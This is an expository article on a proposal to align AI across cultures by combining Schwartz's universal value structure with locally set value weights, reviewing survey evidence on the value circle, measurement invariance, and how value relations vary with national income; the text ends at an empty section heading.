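# Universal Value Structure with Local Priorities as a Design for Aligning AI across Cultures

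## The proposal and the four claims it rests on

Universal value structure with local priorities is a proposal by some AI researchers for building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that serve people from different cultures. It borrows from social psychology the idea that people nearly everywhere experience the same values as compatible or conflicting, though they disagree about which values matter most. Every system would represent the same human values and the same relations among them, while a country, a community or a single user would decide how much each value counts.

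The plan belongs to the field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what a system could align with (instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values) and argues that "human values" does not name a single target. Values vary between people and groups, often conflict, and change over time. Adjustable weights respond to the variation and to the conflicts, since a weight helps settle which value prevails, but they don't account for change unless someone keeps resetting them.

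*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Typically, a person picks the better of two answers from a model, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. But the choice doesn't show why the person made it. Someone who prefers the more cautious of two answers about a career may care about security, or may simply have found that answer better written. An explicit list of values, with a number beside each, would at least let people inspect and dispute the reason.

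### Values, structure and priorities

A *value* here is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that a person treats as a guide in life. The definition follows Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem whose theory several AI researchers have adopted. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz stresses that values apply across situations and that people rank them by importance. Norms are narrower, and two people with the same values can live under quite different norms. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, describe norms as expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, such as disclosing one's sources.

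Schwartz derived the ten basic values in his theory from three requirements of human life: individuals have biological needs, people have to coordinate with one another, and groups have to survive. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because neither goes well unless people restrain impulses that would hurt others.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | Finer values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
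| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image), on the border with security |
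| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or violate social expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility, on the border with self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
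| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern for equality and justice; nature; tolerance |

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the earlier ten values into 19 by separating goals that had shared a label. Security, for example, had covered both safety in one's own surroundings and stability in the wider society, yet a person can care a great deal about one and little about the other. The values still form a continuum, like the colors on a color wheel, and Schwartz has always regarded the borders between them as arbitrary. A researcher can therefore work with all 19, merge neighbors back into ten, or use only the four broad groups, called *higher-order values*. This flexibility is convenient for someone building an AI system, but it also means the designer has to choose the number of weights,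 because the theory does not dictate it.

The values form a ring, called the *value circle*, with universalism next to self-direction where the ring closes. The arrangement is based on the observation that a single act usually affects several values at once. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Values are close together on the circle if the same acts tend to serve them, and far apart if they obstruct each other. Openness to change is opposite conservation. For example, a daughter who spends a religious holiday traveling somewhere new misses the customary family meal. Self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, as when an employee spends the evening on a presentation that could win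 a promotion and so can't help a friend move house. Schwartz notes in *Understanding values* that people do pursue opposing values, but through different acts and at different times.

This pattern of compatibility and conflict is the *value structure*. Psychologists measure it by asking many people how important each value is to them and checking which ratings rise and fall together. *Value priorities*, by contrast, are how important each value is to a person or group relative to the others. A monk and a stock trader may have opposite priorities and still agree that chasing status gets in the way of caring for strangers.

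### The two-level design and its four claims

The *two-level design* turns this distinction into a specification for an AI system. One level holds the value structure, which is the same for everyone. The other holds *weights*, numbers that set how much each value counts when the system chooses between outputs. A locality or a user can change these weights. The full list of weights for one person, group or model is a *value profile*. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Value FULCRA*. They treat Schwartz's ten values as the axes of a space. On their account, people in all cultures recognize these values, and the United States differs from other countries in how much importance it attaches to each one. Alignment then means moving the model's behavior closer to a chosen point in that space.

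AI companies also plan for shared and local levels, though the shared level need not be a value structure. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes adapting one global model to local languages, laws, norms and values, while keeping some rules fixed. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, localization and personalization in ChatGPT should never override a principle ranked above a "guideline", except where localization is for legal compliance. Such a rule is a *normative floor*, a limit that no local or personal weighting may override. The value circle contains no such limit. It shows that power and universalism conflict, which would be just as true for a system that always chose power. Dönmez and Falenska accordingly suggest a universal moral floor with local norms and personal settings above it, and recommend Schwartz's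 oppositions for a different purpose, setting defaults such as cautious or exploratory.

The argument for the two-level design needs four claims:

- The *structure claim*: relations among values are nearly the same everywhere.
- The *priority claim*: the importance people give to those values differs by place or by person.
- The *engineering claim*: a system can hold the relations fixed while someone changes the weights, with predictable results.
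- The *normative claim*: it is right to let a locality or a user set the weights.

Surveys can test the claims about structure and priorities, and Schwartz supports both with questionnaires from dozens of countries. If priorities hardly differed, one set of weights would suit everyone. If the structure differed, the same adjustment could mean different things in different places. For example, extra weight on tradition might go together with conformity in one country but not in another.

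The engineering claim needs experiments on software, because a company could label a slider "tradition" and discover that moving it changes little besides the model's tone. No measurement settles the normative claim. If a survey shows that people in some country care little about tolerance, it remains an open question whether an assistant there should give it little weight too. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of question involved, which values an AI system ought to follow and how to make it follow them.

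### The family firm

A 24-year-old asks an assistant whether to leave the family firm to study abroad. The assistant drafts two answers. Draft A encourages going, for new ideas and a better career. Draft B recommends staying, because the parents need the help and the firm has been in the family for generations. A scoring program rates each draft from 1 to 5 on how well it serves the four higher-order values.

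| | Openness to change | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Draft B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Weights, open profile | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weights, conserving profile | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products and sends the draft with the higher total. Under the open profile, draft A gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.5, and draft B gets 2.3. Under the conserving profile, B gets 3.5 and A gets 2.3. B's lead of two points on self-transcendence, at a weight of 0.3, exactly offsets A's lead of three points on self-enhancement, at a weight of 0.2. The choice therefore depends on whether openness or conservation has the greater weight. If both had a weight of 0.25, the drafts would tie at 2.9.

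The two profiles might belong to two different users, or equally to the 24-year-old and the town where the firm stands. In the second case, the phrase "a locality or a user" leaves open whose weights count, and somebody has to decide. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, favor cultural communities as a unit between one universal standard and full personalization, partly because individual preferences alone cannot determine what is appropriate when relationships and shared expectations are at stake. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, instead let individual users set the weights for their own feeds. Leaving one's parents' business involves both individual preferences and shared expectations, so the question gives some support to each position.

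More oddly, the calculation never uses the relations between values. It scores each value separately and then adds up the weighted scores. If psychologists found that openness and conservation were compatible, the totals would still be 3.5 and 2.3. The conflict between them enters the example only through the scores, because one piece of advice can't easily recommend both going abroad and staying home. Working software can also do without these relations. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that reorders posts on X with the same kind of weighted sum, using sliders for the weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that its library of values encodes no tension or affinity among them.

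### Three jobs for a shared structure

If choosing between answers does not require the value circle, the argument for sharing it must depend on another use, and three are plausible.

A universal value structure could supply a complete list of values, which matters because a system cannot weigh a value that its list omits. If conservation is removed from the family-firm example and the other weights of the conserving profile stay the same, draft A now wins by 1.9 to 1.5, although the user's priorities have not changed. Schwartz criticizes an older, widely used list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach for a similar gap, the omission of tradition and power. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask for a set that covers the main tensions, so that most specific values are special cases of something on the list. The list cannot name everything that anyone cares about, since one catalog they mention contains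 more than two hundred thousand values, rights and duties. The circle helps in looking for gaps, because a missing value might lie between two neighbors. Supplying a list depends less on the structure claim than the other uses do, because people everywhere would have to recognize the values, but the relations among them could vary.

The structure could also let a system estimate missing weights from known ones, which would help because few users will fill in ten weights, let alone 19. Schwartz predicts that if voting for a left-wing party, for example, is most associated with universalism and least with security, its association with the values between them should weaken step by step around the circle. A designer could similarly guess that a user who puts great weight on openness puts little on conservation. But Schwartz places this opposition at right angles to the one between personal success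 and the welfare of others, so knowing the weight on openness is almost no help in estimating how the user balances those two, and the system would have to ask. His rule also describes correlations across many people, so it may not hold for a particular user.

The remaining use of the circle is to help developers anticipate side effects when they change one weight. In the arithmetic above, a designer can change a weight without changing any score. Developers can't adjust a language model's value weights separately in this way, so they steer it with instructions or further training. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) starts from the idea that values form a connected system, so pushing a model toward one value may unintentionally shift others. A developer could use the circle to decide which values to check. After training a model for more security, for example, they would check stimulation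 and self-direction, which lie on the opposite side. This works only if values are related to each other in a model as they are in people, which surveys of people cannot establish.

Side effects can also arise without any change inside the model. When the weights in the family-firm case move from the conserving profile to the open one, the winning draft's score on self-transcendence falls from 4 to 2, even though the weight on self-transcendence stays at 0.3. A designer relying on the circle would expect a loss on conservation, but would have no particular reason to expect the loss on self-transcendence, which results from the particular two drafts available.

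## Schwartz's surveys and the circle of values

The evidence for a shared value structure comes from questionnaires. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and the psychologist Wolfgang Bilsky began with Milton Rokeach's survey, in which people rank two lists of 18 values. When they plotted how the answers correlated, the values formed a ring. Rokeach's lists had gaps, so Schwartz wrote a longer survey and sent it to colleagues around the world.

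*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes this instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey. It lists 56 values, such as "social order" and "a varied life", each with a short explanation. Respondents rate every value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important), or −1 if it is opposed to their values. Before rating the values on a list, they pick out the ones that matter most and least to them, which anchors the scale.

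Schwartz preferred ratings to the rankings Rokeach had asked for, partly because a person may care equally about two values and partly because one culture may reject a value that another admires. Ratings also test the circle more fairly. In a ranking, moving one value up pushes another down, so some conflict between values would appear even if nobody felt any.

### From ratings to a map

Suppose researchers ask a few hundred people to rate one value from each quarter of the circle and get the following correlations (the numbers are invented). A positive number means that people who rate one value highly tend to rate the other highly too.

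| | Achievement | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Achievement | | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Security | | | 0.1 |

*Multidimensional scaling* turns such a table into a map. It draws each value as a point and places more highly correlated values closer together. These four values don't fit on a line, because stimulation and security have to go at opposite ends, which leaves achievement and benevolence too close together in between. They do fit on a flat sheet as a square, with neighbors one unit apart and opposites 1.41 units apart. Schwartz used a variant called smallest space analysis, which only tries to get the order of the distances right. Turning or flipping the map doesn't change its meaning.

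A flat map can't represent every correlation among 56 values exactly, so the program finds the best compromise. It plots only points, and Schwartz and his fellow judges drew the borders between regions by hand. A region confirmed one of the ten basic values if Schwartz had linked at least 70% of its points to that value in advance. The regions also had to spread out from the center like slices of a pie, in the predicted order. At least two judges checked each map for groupings that the theory had not predicted. The method still leaves the analyst some freedom. For example, Schwartz took the flat maps for four samples from three-dimensional solutions.

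### What the first survey found

Schwartz published the first large test in 1992, using 36 samples from 20 countries. On a map that averaged all the samples, the ten values appeared in ten separate regions and in the right arrangement. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to a culture, and Schwartz treats the map only as a prototype for comparison. Contrary to his earlier theory, tradition lay outside conformity, farther from the center, so he revised the theory. Later samples are therefore a better test, because the 1992 data helped to produce the prediction they seem to confirm.

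By 1993 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, and analyzed each sample separately.

| Prediction | Samples in which it held |
|---|---|
| Openness to change lies opposite conservation | 96 of 97 |
| Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence | 94 of 97 |
| At least eight values have their own region or share one with a predicted neighbor | 98% |
| All ten values have their own region or share one with a predicted neighbor | 84% |
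| All ten values have their own region | 29% |
| The values are in exactly the predicted order | 10 of 97 |

The two oppositions are therefore much better supported than the exact order. Schwartz measured how far each sample differed from the predicted order by counting the swaps of neighboring values needed to restore it. The median was 1.7. All but one of the samples came closer to the prediction than a random order would be likely to, but this is a weak test that even a sample needing six swaps could pass. One group of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 swaps and another, from Hebei, needed 6. The match was somewhat better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America.

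Some values were also much more clearly separated from their neighbors than others. Power and achievement each had their own region in more than 90% of samples, while conformity and benevolence did in only about 60%. Schwartz attributes most of the mixing between neighboring values to chance. The mixing is a reason for developers to use a few broad weights. If people in many places barely separate conformity from its neighbors when they rate their values, separate sliders for them may not mean much to users.

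The survey also offers evidence on whether the list of values is complete. Local researchers added values of their own in 19 samples. These additions formed a new region only once, when four values about good citizenship clustered among Polish teachers. Among Polish students, the same values fell within security. Schwartz had suspected that spirituality might be an eleventh basic value, but he left it out because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. He also tried removing whole groups of values, which opened large gaps in the map, while the full survey left no such gaps. These checks make a big omission unlikely, although the researchers who proposed additions already had Schwartz's list.

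### Portraits instead of abstractions

Deciding whether "detachment" is a guiding principle in one's life takes some practice with abstract questions. Schwartz reports that people with little or no education had difficulty with the survey. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, add that it worked less well with adolescents. Lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, because Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015), in *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, name Black South African university students and Ugandan teachers as two groups whose answers had not supported the theory.

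*Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, 2001) presented a more concrete instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each question describes a person by something that matters to that person, and respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves. One portrait in a later version describes a woman who thinks it is important to obey all the laws. The questionnaire never mentions values, so respondents don't need to have thought about their own before.

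They tried it on representative samples in South Africa (3,210 people) and Italy (5,867), and on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. Italy served as a check because the older survey had already worked there. In all three places the relations among values resembled the predicted circle. This suggests that the questionnaire, not the theory, caused the earlier failures. It doesn't quite prove it, because those failures occurred with samples of students and teachers, and the new South African and Ugandan samples were different kinds of groups.

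Schwartz's first survey, the Schwartz Value Survey, made the circle famous but reproduces it poorly by present standards. Psychologists now often measure the match between two maps with Tucker's phi, which equals 1 for a perfect match. A phi above 0.90 counts as a good match and one below 0.85 as a failure. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, the psychologist Ronald Fischer later compared the maps from 53 samples of teachers who took the survey with their overall map and got an average phi of 0.525. The newest portrait questionnaire reaches 0.953 for the same ten values. The claim of a universal structure therefore depends heavily on the portrait questionnaires.

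### Nineteen values in 49 groups

When Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values, data from 6,059 people in ten countries "largely" supported the predicted order. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of this finer circle, surveying 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. Their questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each value.

Schwartz and Cieciuch first checked reliability, meaning whether a person's answers to the three portraits of a value are consistent. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when the answers agree perfectly, and accepted anything above 0.6. Fifteen of the 19 values passed in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Independence of thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. The four higher-order values all passed a stricter threshold of 0.7 in every group. A developer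 could therefore use this questionnaire to measure how much a user cares about each higher-order value, but would have a hard time using it to set a separate weight for humility.

When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the correlations from all 49 groups, weighting each group equally, the 19 values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. They used a less demanding test for the individual groups. They rotated each group's map to fit the pooled map as closely as possible, then used Tucker's phi to measure how well the two matched in the horizontal and vertical directions. The horizontal direction separates values that serve oneself from values that serve others, and all 49 groups scored above 0.90 on it. The vertical direction mostly separates growth from self-protection, and 40 groups scored above 0.90. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85, and a few others, including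 Indonesia and Turkey, were in between. The fit was generally worse in less developed countries.

A high coefficient means that a group's map has about the same shape as the pooled one, but some of the 19 values may still be out of order. Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that the questionnaire reproduces the circular order in almost all the groups, which is a little more than this test can establish. A fair reading is that the general layout appears in nearly all the groups and that the exact order is a property of the average.

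### Where the circle bends: China and Turkey

For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 57 portraits to 9,590 people in China. Both oppositions appeared, but several of the narrower values were out of place. In the theory, being dependable is part of benevolence, next to caring for others. On the Chinese map it lay between self-enhancement and conservation, on the far side of the circle from caring. Personal and societal security were farther from the other conservation values than in the theory, and closer to concern for all people and for nature.

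Wang and colleagues explain this through culture. In China, they argue, someone who wants success needs a reputation for integrity, and people regard their own safety as part of everyone's. The evidence is stronger for security than for dependability, because the three dependability portraits had a reliability of just 0.55, which leaves that value's position uncertain, whereas societal security reached 0.80. Schwartz and Cieciuch also found societal security leaning toward universalism in their pooled data, so the Chinese shift may be a stronger form of a general pattern. Either way, the shift affects what side effects a developer would expect from giving security more weight. Under the standard circle, concern for others would not change much, but the Chinese map suggests that it might rise along with security.

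About 70% of the respondents whose age and sex are known were 20 or younger. The map for respondents in their fifties was quite different, with coefficients of 0.78 and 0.48. Wang and colleagues wonder whether growing up during the Cultural Revolution contributed to the difference, but that group had only 91 people, and a sample that small could easily change the order of the 19 values by chance.

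In Turkey, Tevrüz and colleagues tested the circle with values that didn't come from Schwartz. In earlier studies, researchers had asked Turkish students and adults open questions, such as why people work and what being successful means. They drew 23 goals from the answers, including setting up a family, fulfilling religious duties and being busy. Tevrüz and colleagues gave 593 students at six Istanbul universities these goals along with ten of Schwartz's portraits, one for each basic value.

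The Turkish goals fell into Schwartz's four quarters on the map, which is impressive given where they came from. Goals about knowledge, creativity and meaning clustered in an extra region beside self-direction, which the researchers named intellectualism. But one of the oppositions failed, because students who cared more about openness to change also cared somewhat more about conservation (a correlation of +0.23). Self-enhancement and self-transcendence did conflict, though weakly (−0.11).

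Part of this may come from how people use rating scales. Students who give high marks to everything make every pair of values look compatible, and five of the six correlations among the four higher-order values were positive. When they draw their maps, Schwartz and Cieciuch correct for this by *centering*, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. Tevrüz and colleagues appear to have left the ratings as they were. If the four scores varied by the same amount, centering them would turn the +0.23 into about −0.45. But centering also produces negative correlations, because anyone who is above their own average on one value has to be below it on another. Four centered scores will correlate at about −0.33 on average no matter what people think, so −0.45 is a mild opposition by comparison.

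The centered figure is closer to what a two-level design uses, because the weights in such a system are relative and giving more to tradition leaves less for novelty. The raw figure is closer to what the students reported, which is that many of them value both highly. Tevrüz and colleagues connect this with the Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı's idea that a person can be autonomous while staying closely tied to others. A student who values both may ask an assistant about leaving the family firm and want an answer that respects both wishes, but an assistant that assumes tradition and novelty conflict might never look for such an answer.

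### Measuring the same thing in different places

Comparisons like these assume that the questionnaire works the same way everywhere. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance* and test it with a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × importance of the value + noise

The loading is how strongly people's answers to a portrait depend on the value it measures. The intercept is the answer people tend to give at a fixed level of that value. In *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, Cieciuch and Davidov (2012) describe three levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

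| Grade | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare | Result in the 49 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which portraits belong to which value | The general pattern | Held for three higher-order values, and for self-enhancement after a repair |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values relate to each other and to other things | Held for three higher-order values, nearly held for self-enhancement after the repair |
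| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores | Failed for all four |

The last step is the hardest. Suppose people in two countries care equally about conformity, but in one of them admitting to breaking rules is embarrassing, so everyone there rates the law-abiding portrait half a point higher. That country's average rises by half a point even though the value is no more important there. The correlations within the country stay the same, because adding half a point to everyone's answer doesn't change the differences between people.

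Comparing relations among values therefore places fewer requirements on a questionnaire than comparing averages does. The same data can be good evidence for the structure claim but poor evidence for ranking countries by how much they care about tradition. Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to publish norms for their 49 groups for this reason. A developer can let users set their own weights without comparing countries, but default weights based on national averages depend on the comparison of averages that failed.

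Schwartz and Cieciuch tested metric invariance separately for each higher-order value. These tests show that the portraits of a value such as conservation measure it in the same way across groups, but only the maps address whether conservation conflicts with openness in every group, as the circle predicts.

There is also a problem with Schwartz and Cieciuch's claim that metric invariance is enough to compare value hierarchies, meaning the order of importance of values within each country. If people in one country rate every portrait half a point higher, the order stays the same. If they rate only the law-abiding portrait higher, the average for conformity rises and may overtake that of another value, which would change the country's hierarchy.

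Comparisons across fewer countries do better. Cieciuch and Davidov found that a 40-portrait version allowed comparisons of averages between Germany and Poland for nine of the ten basic values. The 21-portrait version in the European Social Survey, a large survey that many European countries repeat every two years, reached metric invariance for only seven values and failed the scalar test across the full set of countries. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, examined the 19 values in eight countries, most of them European. Ten values had scalar invariance under the strict test, and all 19 did under a test that tolerates small random differences in loadings and intercepts. The problem extends beyond values. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across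 cultures*, reviewed 233 publications on personality, including values and beliefs, and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures.

### Does it matter if invariance fails?

Some researchers think the tests themselves are at fault. The political scientist Christian Welzel compares "emancipative" values, which concern freedom of choice and equality of opportunity, across countries. *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) contains a reply in which Welzel objects to judging a measure mainly by whether its questions correlate with each other. He thinks it matters more whether the total score is related to the things outside the questionnaire that it should be related to.

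Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add a mathematical argument. A group whose average answer is near either end of the scale has little room to vary. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 2.5 if answers average 3.5, but only about 1 if they average 5.8. Less variation also changes the correlations among the questions, so the test indicates a difference in meaning where there may only be a difference in level. In their rejoinder to critics, *Against the Mainstream*, they call failed invariance an arithmetic artifact of this kind.

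Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject Welzel and colleagues' argument on conceptual and statistical grounds. They disagree partly about what a score is. On the usual view, a value is something in a person that causes their answers, so the answers ought to correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat the score more like a price index, which adds up separate components whether or not they move together. Meuleman and colleagues respond that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for this view and ignore how hard it makes checking an instrument. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, partly share the unease about relying on one statistical tool, but point out that a score can be related to everything it should be and still be biased.

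For a developer choosing weights, the point about bias is the most serious. A researcher studying whether a value becomes more common as countries grow richer can tolerate a few distorted averages, since the trend across 80 countries may still hold. A company setting the defaults for one country can't, because any error in that country's average carries over into the defaults its users get. Welzel and colleagues may well be right that the tests exaggerate differences in meaning. That would be a reason to trust national averages more in general, but it wouldn't show which ones are accurate.

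### Who answered the questionnaires

Of the 97 samples in the 1994 test, 41 consisted of schoolteachers and 42 of university students. Schwartz wrote that the test was "limited to contemporary literate cultures". Most of the 49 newer samples were convenience samples, meaning researchers recruited whoever they could reach, and many consisted of young people. The Vietnamese respondents were 20 years old on average, and the Ghanaians were 23 and answered in English. The representative samples in South Africa and Italy are more reassuring, and so is the European Social Survey, although it covers one continent. Schwartz later counted 210 samples from 67 countries for the first survey, but more samples don't help much if most come from the same kinds of people.

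Students and teachers in different countries have spent years in classrooms, most live in cities, and many have encountered the same ideas about careers and personal choice. Some of the agreement among their maps could come from that shared experience. The South African and Ugandan results count against this explanation. So does the 1994 test, where the 12 samples of mixed adults matched the circle about as well as the other samples.

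Researchers appear not to have tested the circle in small-scale societies, such as groups of hunter-gatherers or villages without schools. The claim that its structure holds nearly everywhere is so far supported only for places where they have handed out questionnaires. Schwartz derived the ten values from needs that every human group has, so his theory predicts that the circle would appear in small-scale societies too. But he also suggests that universalism emerges only once people have contact with outsiders. Where people rarely deal with strangers, benevolence toward one's own group and concern for all humanity may therefore not be neighboring values.

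## How relations between values change with national income

A map of values shows which pairs are more positively correlated than others, but not whether people who care more about one value also tend to care more about its neighbor. If every correlation among the values rose by 0.3, the ranking of the correlations would stay the same, and so would a map based on that ranking. A system that guesses a user's missing weights needs the correlations themselves, because their sign determines whether a high weight on one value predicts a high or low weight on another.

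Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, calculated these correlations from the answers of 466,047 people in 104 countries. They combined ten surveys: six rounds of the European Social Survey, which has 21 portraits; Schwartz's original survey, answered by separate samples of teachers and students; and two waves of the World Values Survey, which covers many countries outside Europe but has only ten portraits, one for each basic value. They averaged each person's answers into centered scores for the four higher-order values and correlated the scores within each of 376 national samples, so differences between countries' averages did not affect the correlations.

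| Pair | Place on the circle | Average correlation | Lowest and highest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 | −0.86 to −0.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | Neighbors | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the next pair) |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbors | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the pair above) |
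| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Neighbors | 0.09 | −0.36 to 0.60 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbors | 0.08 | −0.45 to 0.55 |

Both opposing pairs had negative correlations in every sample. Openness and self-transcendence correlated negatively in 375 of the 376 samples, as did conservation and self-enhancement, although the values in each pair are next to each other on the circle. The correlations for the last two pairs in the table were positive in some places and negative in others. In the 2012 round of the European survey, conservation and self-transcendence correlated positively in 20 of 29 countries, and openness and self-enhancement did so in 14. Rudnev (2018) points out in *Relations between values vary with economic development* that the correlation between openness and self-enhancement was negative in France and strongly positive in Slovakia.

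### What centering builds in

As with the Turkish students' answers, centering alone makes four scores correlate at about −0.33 on average. To see why, suppose the scores vary equally, each with variance v, and always add up to the same total. Since the total never changes, its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of the four variances plus twice the six covariances, so:

4v + 12rv = 0, which gives r = −1/3

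Here r is the average correlation among the six pairs. The six averages in the table have a mean of −0.32, close to the theoretical value. The match need not be exact in real data, partly because the European questionnaire has six portraits for conservation and only four for self-enhancement.

So −0.33 is a better point of comparison than zero. Rudnev and colleagues describe openness and self-transcendence as consistently incongruent, but the average correlation between the two, −0.41, is only slightly below what unrelated values would produce. The correlation of 0.09 between openness and self-enhancement is close to zero but well above this baseline. The baseline moves closer to zero with more values, since the average correlation for k scores is −1/(k − 1), which gives −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for 19.

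The constraint also applies to each score separately. If the total never varies and the four scores vary equally, the correlations of any one score with the other three must add up to −1. The six correlations must then form three equal pairs. For example, the correlation between openness and self-transcendence must equal the one between conservation and self-enhancement. Two of the three pairs in the table match almost perfectly (−0.41 with −0.41, and 0.09 with 0.08). The opposing pairs match less well because real scores don't vary equally. The table's six correlations therefore contain closer to two independent findings.

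Rudnev and colleagues repeated their analysis without centering. Almost all the correlations became positive, even those between opposing values, but their rank order stayed similar. Because the two versions are biased in opposite directions, we can't tell from the data whether people who care more about novelty care less about tradition in absolute terms. The data do show that openness and conservation have a lower correlation than neighboring values do.

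### From a circle toward a line

Schwartz's circle has two diagonals. One separates a *social focus* (conservation and self-transcendence) from a *person focus* (openness and self-enhancement). The other separates *growth* (openness and self-transcendence) from *self-protection* (conservation and self-enhancement). If the second contrast disappeared, the circle would flatten into a line running from concern for society and other people to concern for oneself.

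On a perfect circle, the centered correlations are 0 between neighbors and −1 between opposites. On a perfect line, they are 1 between the two social values and between the two personal values, and −1 for every other pair. The averages above fall between these patterns. If the four scores vary equally, the share of variation along a diagonal is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between the two values at the same end. The social–personal diagonal gets (1 + 0.09) / 2, or about 54%, and the growth–protection diagonal gets (1 − 0.41) / 2, or about 30%. The growth–protection share would be 14% in a sample with the lowest observed correlation (−0.72) and 54% in one with the highest (0.08).

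National income predicts part of this variation. Rudnev and colleagues used gross national income per person, adjusted for prices and put on a logarithmic scale. After they controlled for average years of schooling, a country one standard deviation higher in income had these differences in its correlations:

| Pair | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | +0.11 |
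| Conservation and self-enhancement | +0.08 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | −0.06 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | −0.12 |
| Openness to change and conservation | 0.00 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −0.01 |

Centering makes the differences add up to zero, so they are best understood as a single shift in which, in richer countries, the growth values conflict less with each other and the two social values are less closely tied. Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the structure tends to have one dimension in less developed countries and two in more developed ones. This is only a tendency. Income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples, depending on the pair of values, so even for the pair it explained best, most of the variation has other sources. Schooling alone explained at most 13% and income inequality less than 9%.

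The proposed explanation draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory that people turn to self-fulfillment once they have met needs such as food and safety. Few people give priority to growth where survival takes up most people's attention. People who are less occupied with survival can pursue a wider range of goals, and their priorities vary in more ways.

Schooling doesn't fit this account well. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more schooling had correlations closer to the single line. Rudnev and colleagues suspect that the overlap between schooling and income may have distorted the estimate, but they also suggest that schools teach children to contrast their own interests with those of others. If schools do have this effect, "development" is too broad a name for the cause, because income and schooling, two of its usual components, have opposite effects.

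### Earlier reports of a flattened circle

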